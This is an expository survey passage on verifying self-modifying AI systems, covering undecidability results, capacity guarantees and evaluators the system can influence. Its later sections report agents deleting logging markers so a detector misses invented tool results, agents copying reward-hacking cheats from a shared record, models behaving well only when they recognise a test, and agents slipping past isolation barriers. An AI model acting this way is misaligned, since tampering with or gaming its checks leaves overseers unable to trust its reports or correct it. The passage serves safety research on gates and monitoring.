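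### Proofs under the three pressures

Each additional candidate needs its own proof, but checking a proof takes little computing time and uses up no risk budget. If there is a 1% chance that the specification, the hardware assumptions or the checker contains a serious flaw, the risk from such a flaw is at most 1%, whether the laboratory checks ten changes or ten million. But checking more changes makes it more likely that a proposer will find a flaw if there is one, especially if it is searching for any change that passes. The gate could then accept the same kind of unsafe change repeatedly.

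The checker rejects any change without a proof, however large or strange the change is. The danger is a change that nobody foresaw when writing the specification. For example, a rule about files, written before an agent could make telephone calls, doesn't limit its calls. The old theorems also don't apply to a new type of chip or a new architecture until somebody writes new axioms for it.

The gate rejects any change whose proof is unfinished, so it rejects more changes when time is short. In Burtsev's model, those rejections lower χ, the share of each gain that reaches the next version, and so lower R. AI that writes proofs quickly reduces this effect. People still need a long time to write careful specifications, but a laboratory in a hurry could avoid that delay by requiring proofs of narrower and narrower properties, and every version would still pass the gate with a correct proof.

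## What no general checker can decide and which restrictions help

A gate that requires proofs has to reject some good candidates. Results in computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't calculate, show that no automatic gate, with or without proofs, can judge every possible program correctly, but a developer doesn't have to build one that does.

### Rice's theorem

No checker can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program will ever send the message "launch". If such a checker existed, a developer could use it to find out whether any program, X, finishes. The developer would write a new program that runs X with its messages suppressed and then sends "launch". The new program would send the message exactly when X finishes, so checking it would reveal whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every X.

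In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have it and others don't. No procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether a given program has such a property. Properties of the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, can be easy to decide, but safety usually depends on what a program does.

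Rice's theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but it doesn't imply that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a program whose only instruction is "reply 1" gives the same reply to every input, as anyone can see by reading it.

### A candidate that reverses the gate's decision

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of argument to self-modification. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the incumbent. The gate is a program V that always stops, and V(p, q) = 1 means "replace incumbent p with candidate q". Ideally, V would accept every improvement and nothing else.

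Let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0, and let the candidate q work as follows:

1. Run V(p, q).
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

The candidate needs a copy of its own code to do this, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees it can have. If V accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so V has accepted a non-improvement. If V rejects q, q outputs 1, so V has missed an improvement. Adding a special rule to V for this candidate creates a different gate, which a new q defeats in the same way.

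Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed incumbent, their result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate, q, that defeats the gate. The same construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour and takes at least two comparable values, including a safety score. They compare q to systems that game their evaluators, but the comparison is loose because real systems usually exploit mistakes in a test, whereas q would defeat even a gate designed to measure exactly the right thing.

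### Easier tasks, random gates and hidden gates

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can always return an improvement from a proposer's list that contains one, even if the gate may read the proposer's code and doesn't have to judge every candidate. In their proof, the proposer lists one special candidate followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The special candidate runs the gate to find out which item it will return, then outputs 0 if the gate returns the special candidate and 1 if it doesn't. A gate that returns the special candidate has therefore returned a non-improvement, and any other gate has missed the only improvement on the list.

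Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins, finishes on every sequence of flips, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. A slower gate could then work through all the sequences and choose the more probable answer, which would always be right. Since no gate is always right, the random gate can't exist.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to build, but q still exists. A proposer that sees enough of the gate's decisions may also learn to predict them.

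The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because they assume that the gate is a program. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automated loop. But this gap in the theorems is no evidence that people do better. A reviewer who has one afternoon to read a million lines of code will miss things for lack of time.

### Checking with a time limit

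The guarantee becomes possible again if success means success within a time limit. In the bounded version, the gate considers at most B candidates. It allows T_E steps to generate each one and T steps to run it. It returns the first candidate that outputs 1 in time, provided that the incumbent doesn't. The whole procedure takes at most about

T + B(T_E + T)

simulated steps. If the proposer generates its candidates in time, the gate never returns a candidate that fails to improve the timed score, and it never misses an improvement among the B candidates.

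The reversing candidate no longer works, because the gate simulates each candidate for up to T steps and so takes more than T steps to run. A candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would run out of time and score 0. The limits can differ between cases, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

The first difficulty is computing time. If each run takes an hour, testing 100 candidates on one input takes 100 hours. Testing every input of 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, would require 2¹⁰⁰ runs per candidate, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second. Interaction multiplies the cases just as quickly. An agent that takes 20 actions and can see any of ten results after each one has up to 10²⁰ possible histories. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can still calculate an exact average score in such cases, but only with exact probabilities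 for everything the environment might do, which no developer has for the internet.

The other drawback is that the guarantee covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that all pass a perfect check while the system gets worse, even though no updated version tries to deceive the check. For example, a system might solve all ten of its tasks but always finish just after the time limit, so its timed score is 0. The first update lets it solve one task in time but leaves it unable to solve another, which raises the timed score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. Each later update makes the same trade, and after five updates both scores are 5.

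Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit would reveal the loss. Nobody yet knows how well this works if the proposer adapts to the schedule.

### Certifying safety before a rewrite

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a currently safe system that a fixed rule is about to rewrite. It concludes that no algorithm can determine in advance whether the new version will be safe, and that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

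In the paper, a safety property is a set of acceptable behaviours, and Φ is a rule that turns any program x into a successor Φ(x). The main theorem is about the set

{x : x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe}

The programs whose safety Φ doesn't change include both safe programs that stay safe and unsafe programs that stay unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide which programs belong to this set, given some conditions on Φ, one of which is that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of belonging to this set.

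The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion about systems known to be safe. Membership in the set can be undecidable merely because nobody can tell whether x is safe today, whereas the original question assumed that x is known to be safe. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ removes every answer except the one to input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so it is trivial to predict that a program known to be safe will have an unsafe successor.

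The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers 1 to input 0. On that input, its successor runs the old program on input 1 and answers 1 once that run finishes. Even if we know the old program is safe, predicting whether its successor is safe requires solving the halting problem.

Under other rules, a system can keep changing and stay safe. Amin's interpreter can gain new behaviour with every accepted proof and still give all its old results. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict the permitted rewrites, though the system would then improve itself less. This concession contradicts the broader claim that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

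The definition of Φ also excludes much real self-modification, because it requires programs with the same behaviour to have successors with the same behaviour. A coding agent reads source code, so it may write different patches for two programs that behave identically.

The model also has no step for checking a rewrite before it is used. Since Φ is computable, a developer can generate the successor and examine it before running it. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking takes time, during which an unchecked version may already be acting, but this happens only if the developer starts the new version before the check ends.

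#### Finite tests and chains of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for any method that tests finitely many inputs, there is a series of versions that pass every test and behave badly on all other inputs. The paper extends this limit on testing to every checker that finishes, on the grounds that a checker can't examine infinitely many behaviours. But a checker can read the code instead of running it. For example, reading the program "reply 1" is enough to know what it does on every input.

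According to a related argument in the paper, an AI supervisor that can fully check a general AI must itself be a general AI that modifies itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Proof checkers are a counterexample, because they never change and can still verify proofs about far more complicated programs.

### Systems built to be checked

Engineers can choose which programs they build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and argue that the architecture should guarantee alignment. Developers would build systems only from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned.

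If an agent writes programs in a language whose only instruction for changing files works in a single folder, no program in that language can alter a file anywhere else, so one proof covers infinitely many programs. Other properties are harder to preserve. Reading a private file may be harmless, and so may sending a message, but a program that does both can leak the file. The developer therefore has to prove that every permitted combination of operations is safe, not just each operation by itself.

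Melo and colleagues also propose requiring every AI to reach a final state in a finite number of steps. This would settle whether the program finishes, but a program that deletes a company's records and then stops would meet the requirement.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines isn't enough. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true of all finite structures, so none can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But a laboratory mainly needs an answer for the machine it is about to run. That question is decidable, although deciding it may take far too much computation, as calculating perfect play in chess does. A well-chosen design can also make a general proof possible, as the folder example shows, because the theorem only rules out an algorithm that decides every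 statement.

A developer who wants to allow arbitrary programs can instead use a gate that searches for a safety proof until a deadline and rejects the candidate program if it finds none. The impossibility theorems don't rule out such a gate, because it may reject some safe programs.

### What the rejections cost

Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires proofs must miss infinitely many improvements. A program could list everything the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list exactly the true improvements, because that would require identifying all the incumbents that never output 1, including those that run forever.

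A gate that misses one improvement misses infinitely many, because adding different comments to the missed candidate's code produces more missed candidates. The infinite count therefore doesn't show what share of improvements the gate misses or how valuable they are. With this particular score, the only difficulty is proving that the incumbent scores 0. If the developer can prove that, the only other proof the gate needs is a record of the candidate's run ending in the output 1.

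Safety is harder to prove, because a record of a finite run cannot show that a program will never do something forbidden. The program might still do it later. As with the Gödel machine's rewrites, some safe candidates cannot be proved safe in the gate's formal system, so the gate has to reject them.

A developer can sometimes recover these candidates by running each one inside a small monitor that blocks forbidden actions, a technique called shielding. The safety proof then has to cover only the monitor. Gumbau Mezquita describes shielding as a sacrifice of the agent's abilities, but if the candidate was already safe, the monitor never intervenes, and the candidate keeps its improvement with a small loss of speed.

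Shielding works only if the monitor can recognise a forbidden action before it happens. This is easy when the action is writing to the wrong folder, but not when it is helping a customer commit fraud. A developer would most need to know how many useful changes to real AI systems a gate would reject for lack of a proof, and none of these papers estimates that number.

### Capacity and learning from finite data

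Another limit concerns what a system can learn from a finite number of examples. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that rewrite how they learn. They ask when data can still guarantee that such an agent will do well on new cases. The guarantee has to be distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any source of data, provided the examples are drawn independently from it.

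The answer depends on capacity, which is how many different patterns a family of models can fit. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

Suppose an agent learns which payments need a person's approval and considers only rules of the form "ask about every payment above a certain limit". Moving the limit can label a single $50 payment either way. With payments of $50 and $80, no limit makes the agent ask about the $50 payment but not the $80 one, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that ask about every payment between a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two different payments in any way, but with three different payments they can't select the smallest and largest without the middle one.

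If the rule can depend on whether a polynomial of degree d in the payment amount is positive, the VC dimension is d + 1. With no limit on d, the agent can fit any set of past decisions about different amounts, so a perfect fit gives no assurance about the next payment.

For a family with capacity K and n independent examples, the measured error of every model in the family is within

ε = c√[(K + ln(1/δ))/n]

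of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is a constant. Taking c as 1 for illustration, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence give an ε of 3.6 percentage points if K is 10 and 32 points if K is 1,000.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if all the models the agent can reach, taken together, have finite capacity. If their capacity is unlimited, no number of examples is enough for every possible source of data.

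The revised version of the paper limits the capacity of all the reachable families combined. An earlier version limited the capacity of each family separately, which isn't sufficient. A family that contains a single rule has a capacity of 0, so an agent that could switch to any such family after seeing the data could stay within the limit and still memorise every example.

An agent that loses this guarantee may still learn well. Modern neural networks often do well on new cases even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of self-modifications, citing a set of small experiments. In one, an agent that kept expanding its capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent whose capacity was capped. Their strongest theorems about agents that destroy their own ability to learn also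 assume that the agent is rewarded for capacity itself, a reward few developers would give it.

### A validation margin and a capacity cap

Wang and colleagues propose a guardrail with two conditions. The candidate's error on validation data must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the incumbent's, where τ is a margin that the developer chooses. The candidate must also belong to a reference family with capacity at most K, which the developer fixes before seeing the validation data.

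The 2ε allows for the worst case, in which the validation data make the incumbent look worse than it is by ε and the candidate look better by ε. Writing R for true error and R̂ for measured error,

R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ

so every accepted update lowers the true error by at least τ. Because ε covers every model in the family at once, the gate can test any number of candidates on the same validation data. By contrast, an e-value gate that limits the chance of any false acceptance has to divide its risk budget among them.

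The margin also limits the number of accepted updates. If the error starts at 30% and the best model in the family has an error of 10%, a τ of 2 points allows at most ten updates. With K = 10 and 10,000 validation examples, each update would need a measured gain of at least 9.2 points.

Large models require more data than anyone could collect. For a common type of neural network with W parameters, the known limit on capacity is proportional to W log W. With seven billion parameters and all constants set to 1, this limit is about 1.6 × 10¹¹. Reducing ε to one percentage point would then take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ validation examples.

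Wang and colleagues suggest tracking simpler quantities, such as the number of parameters or tools an agent has, which could give a useful warning of rapid growth. But the revised paper notes that limiting each architecture's capacity doesn't limit their combined capacity, so capping these quantities doesn't by itself provide the guarantee.

### Whether a cap can cover new architectures

New architectures are a problem for the cap because the developer has to choose the reference family in advance and can't list architectures that nobody has invented. A parameter cap may also miss a switch to a new architecture, since the new one can fit more patterns with the same number of parameters.

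A developer could cap the length of the program instead. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) programs of at most b bits, whatever architecture they describe. A family of N models has a capacity (VC dimension) of at most log₂ N, so all these programs together have a capacity of at most b. By this measure, any computer with fixed memory already has finite capacity, so the condition Wang and colleagues state is easy to meet. In practice, the capacity must also be small enough for the available data.

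The capacity of a set of candidate models can be small even if the models are large. Suppose a laboratory fixes its training data, random seeds and training code, then lets a proposer change that code using at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. Each change leads to one trained model, so the set of candidates has a capacity of at most 1,000, even though each model may have billions of weights. The standard bound for a finite family then requires about 3.5 million validation examples to measure every candidate's error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A new architecture that took 12,500 characters to describe would require about 350 million.

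A cap can cover architectures nobody has thought of yet, but the data required grows in proportion to the amount of new code. The cap applies to all changes combined since the laboratory drew its validation data, and any new training data the proposer selects would count towards it. Wang and colleagues let the cap rise as data accumulate, so improvement doesn't have to stop. But if research sped up faster than data collection, the laboratory would have to reject more candidates or accept a weaker guarantee. Human safety judgments would probably be the scarcest data.

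Capacity may also affect whether people can still correct a system. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a system whose capacity is very large relative to the number of corrections it receives could memorise each correction as an exception without changing its general behaviour. In a small experiment, they trained one model up to a fixed limit and another well past it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same corrective training then raised accuracy on separate correction data by 0.50 percentage points in the first model and 0.44 in the second. Both gains varied by more than 0.3 points, so this is weak evidence.

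Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their guardrail works only if the agent can't rewrite it. An agent with write access could raise K or reduce the validation margin, and its later updates would pass without meeting the original conditions.

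## When the system can influence its own evaluator

A self-modifying system can defeat a gate without changing the gate's rules. Whether a gate counts wins, measures distances or checks capacity, it relies on evidence from outside the gate, which the system can often influence. The system may find a weakness in a fixed test, edit the code that reports results, help train its own judge, or behave differently once it recognises a test. Some of this is cheating, but much of it is ordinary error that persists because it doesn't lower the score.

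### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs with benchmark scores. The system starts with one simple coding agent, built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts, the system turns the logs into a proposal for a new feature, and the agent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

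Success on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains were mostly real, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, which were not used to select it.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the language model from imitating tool calls. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, including reports that tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers' detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever it really used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

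One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had disobeyed instructions by removing the logging markers that the detector relied on, so the model could keep inventing results undetected. Another agent scored 1.67 without tampering.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that tampering was more frequent when they didn't. Hiding the code couldn't prevent tampering, because the agent's own program still wrote the log that the detector read. A larger test wouldn't have helped either, because the markers would have been missing from 300 tasks just as they were from the three used for the score. The archive did help, because it keeps every change as readable code and a person could see the deleted lines, whereas an edit to a model's weights leaves no record that is as easy to read.

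The system has had several successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a task. *Hyperagents* makes the improvement procedure editable but keeps the evaluation fixed, and its main experiments also fix the rule for choosing parents. Even a fixed evaluation can do damage if its tasks are bad. Later versions of that system learned to skip identity checks because a benchmark used self-signed certificates.

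### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Many tasks have no benchmark, so the agent writes its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Atari games. A language model started with a weak game-playing program and a few tests, and could edit both in each of ten rounds. The researchers measured the program's real score in hidden games with slightly altered dynamics.

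Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's Pong program passed all its tests but lost every point in the game.

This could happen without the models cheating. The same model wrote the program and the tests, so a wrong assumption about the game could easily end up in both. Two obvious rules did little good. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, but a test can become stricter about a situation that rarely comes up in play. The other required the program to beat a trivial opponent program. On Breakout, each rule left four of six models with a lower average score than having no rule.

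Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any gate that uses only evidence from inside the loop. Let P₊ be the distribution of that evidence for candidates at least as good as the incumbent, and P₋ the distribution for worse ones. A gate accepts when the evidence falls in some set. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to any one set, so

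true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate ≤ TV(P₊, P₋)

where "true" and "false" here refer to good and worse candidates. Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes its own tests, and 95% of good candidates and 85% of worse ones pass. The distance is 0.10, so a gate that accepts 90% of the good candidates must also accept at least 80% of the worse ones.

In the extreme case, the distance between two updates' readings is zero. *DoppelVet* (2026) defines two updates as equivalent for a verifier if they produce identical readings on every task in a fixed set. For example, two new skills might finish the same tasks in the same number of steps, while one of them leaves a customer's file open to the public. No analysis of those readings can tell the two skills apart, so the gate needs a different kind of reading.

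### A wrong verifier in a robot's memory

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to control robots, test them, and save useful code and notes for later tasks. In one setting the agent practised in simulation without an outside judge, so it had to build its own success detector.

One run with Claude Opus 5 calibrated its detector on sixteen attempts. Nothing had moved in the three that failed, so a detector that took any movement for success could have classified all sixteen correctly. Three failures are also too few to show that a detector is reliable. Even if they had been a random sample, a detector that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of failures, at 95% confidence.

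The detector passed 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent stopped as soon as the detector reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, and every later session started with those notes. The run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without that detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Luck may account for some of the gap, since another pair of identical runs in the project differed by 20.9 points.

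An agent can also make a valid test too easy by choosing the conditions. On a real robot, the agents reset the scene themselves between attempts, and practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that point. When a person then set up ten new scenes for each of the six programs, only one succeeded on all ten, and two succeeded on four each. In a task to push a T-shaped block into place, 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the person's 10 scenes.

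Errors like these do more harm in physical systems. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out that a robot can reinforce a scoring error and then act on it, and that restoring old software doesn't repair a broken object.

### Judges that evolve with what they judge

A fixed evaluator has its own weaknesses. Scores on a benchmark eventually approach 100%, and no benchmark can measure whether a scientific paper is good. Some researchers therefore let the evaluator improve too, though Chen and colleagues found few systems that improve their evaluators without human review.

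Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, divide the search into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen judge scores every agent while challengers compete for its place. At the end, a challenger takes over only if it agrees better with a fixed set of reference answers, such as human grades. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, so that scores from two judges never mix. If the measured accuracy of each judge is within η of its true accuracy Q on the reference set, then

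Q(new judge) ≥ Q(old judge) − 2η

If η is 3 percentage points, a replacement judge could be up to 6 points worse than the one it replaced. Selecting repeatedly on the same reference set adds the bias that comes from reusing validation tasks.

The method worked well for programming, where tests can check whether code is correct. A coding agent that evolved alongside a code reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent found by a search with a fixed evaluator.

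The results on writing are harder to interpret because only AI reviewers judged the papers. Acceptance by a panel of four rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. One reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier ones had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the reference decisions. Similar rates are fair only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, which nobody measured.

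A result on mathematical proofs shows that a grader can give inflated scores to a system it evolved with. Three graders gave the evolved proof-writing agent an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline that people had designed. One of the graders had evolved in the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed pipeline 4.08.

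Automatic repair can still make an evaluator better when there is something reliable to compare it with. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes programs that check whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. On 450 simple tasks, the checkers disagreed with a reference evaluation 159 times, and the checker was wrong in 76 of those cases. The repair procedure fixed 68 of the 76, and the checkers' agreement with human judges rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. This method can't find mistakes that the checker and the reference share.

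### Safety decline without tampering

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong without an attacker. In one simulation, a customer-service agent kept a memory of past cases and the ratings they earned. These ratings were its evaluator. The agent behaved safely on test questions for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

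The researchers also wrote 40 short histories of this kind, in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. They never chose such an action without the histories. The test shows that the models are susceptible, but it does not measure how often such histories arise in real use.

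In other experiments, safety declined because the score did not measure it. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds distilling strategies from ordinary programming tasks. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The baseline prompt had no strategies, so another long block of coding advice might have had a similar effect.

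A second system searched for the workflow that solved the most programming problems and settled on one that makes three attempts and chooses the best. A reviewer who read this workflow would have found nothing wrong with it, but the system's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favored the more detailed answer, which tends to be the more harmful one when the request is harmful.

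Simple remedies recovered part of the loss, but none restored the original level. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a warning to the workflow's selection step raised that system's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. After a model had trained itself on its own data, a short round of safety training raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

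Later work suggests the same. Pu and colleagues cite one study in which acceptance scores rose while externally measured correctness fell. They also cite a survey that found little evidence on whether repairs last in later versions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many self-improving systems run several agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

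When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, and team agents cheated in 4 of 68 when they did not.

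The record then had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. When the record noted that a later audit had overturned the approval, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the record also supplies a method that works, whatever its label.

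Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, while 82% cheated if the record had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure without warnings, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

How long the habit lasts is less clear. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

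Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every problem had a test that honest work could not pass, which created an unusually strong temptation to cheat.

For a self-improving system, the archive of earlier versions is a shared record of this kind. Even if a gate correctly rejects a candidate that tampered with its tests, the proposer might learn how to tamper by reading the rejected code. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting such candidates from the archive prevents this.

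### When a model recognises a test

A candidate that can tell a test from real use can pass by behaving well only during the test, without altering the evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes it hard to know how well good behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in real use, although considering the possibility doesn't mean the model acted on it.

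Suppose a candidate takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then fails 0.08% of tests. It has a 79% chance of getting through 300 test runs without a failure, whereas a candidate that couldn't recognise tests would have a 0.2% chance. A tester who saw no failures would conclude that the candidate fails in under 1% of real tasks, when the true rate is 2%.

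Repeated testing makes the problem worse through selection. If one in ten of these unsafe candidates can recognise tests, that tenth will make up about 97% of the unsafe candidates that pass. The gate would fill the system's ancestry with versions that are good at spotting tests, even if no version was trying to deceive anyone.

### AI as a judge of safety research

When AI systems do safety research, people may not have time to read and judge all their proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

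With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points, so the best model may have been guessing, and the newer ones may be no worse than it was. The gap between the models and the human estimate is too large to be chance. General capability rose quickly in those months, but there is no sign that this skill did.

AI does much better at safety research when it can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

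The two results are compatible. An agent with a reliable score needs little judgment to try many methods and keep the best. Choosing between two proposals before anyone has run them takes judgment about what matters and what is likely to work. For a safety gate, this suggests letting AI propose methods that are tested against measures people have chosen and protected, but not yet letting it decide which measures are worth having. Those measures must still be valid, because agents that search hard for a lower deception score may find methods that lower the score without reducing deception.

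### Separating the proposer from the judge

Guo and colleagues built a gate that takes the final decision away from the agent. The agent can still write its own tests, but a hidden audit compares each candidate with the incumbent and rejects those that score clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted its candidate. On Breakout, the audited programs ended with higher average scores than unprotected ones for all six models.

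With equal numbers of proposals, the average final score across four models was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with a gate that used only the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the outside audit. So about four fifths of the gain came from having any gate that could keep the incumbent, and the outside audit added the rest. This is a weaker case for outside evidence than the paper makes. However, the agent's tests in a game at least measure something close to the goal, but they would add nothing for a safety property they don't cover.

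The audit could also be wrong. In one run it scored a candidate at 14.2 and the incumbent at 12.7, but the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

A separate judge can be the same model as the proposer. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats was the same model as the agents that wrote them, but it was given a clear rule and the code, and it didn't have to pass the test itself. Still, a judge from the same family may share the proposer's blind spots, and the AI reviewers' preference for AI-written papers suggests that some do.

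#### Evaluators that the candidate can't write to

Write protection is the easiest remedy, but it has to cover more than the test files. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector failed because the candidate controlled the log. A protected evaluator should therefore record tool calls itself, from outside the candidate's program. The acceptance threshold, the record of past decisions and the notes in which an agent stores its verdicts also need write protection.

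Isolation can also fail by letting information reach the agents. Wang and colleagues ran their judge separately from the agents and passed it only the finished program. Agents still found ways around the barrier, such as reading the shapes of objects from files they were not supposed to use. A developer should have someone try to get around the barrier before relying on it.

#### Fresh hidden tasks

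Hidden tasks work only while they stay hidden from the system being tested. When Guo and colleagues let agents see the audit's scores, average results fell for five of six models and stayed the same for the sixth. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, but each model had only three runs, and results varied widely between runs.

Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat is never recorded as accepted work. Hidden tests would have caught the programs in those experiments, which produced the answer needed to pass a particular visible test. They are less effective against a model that recognises tests in general. Testing such a model requires tasks that look like real use, and the surest way to get them is to draw them from real use.

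#### Human reference judgements

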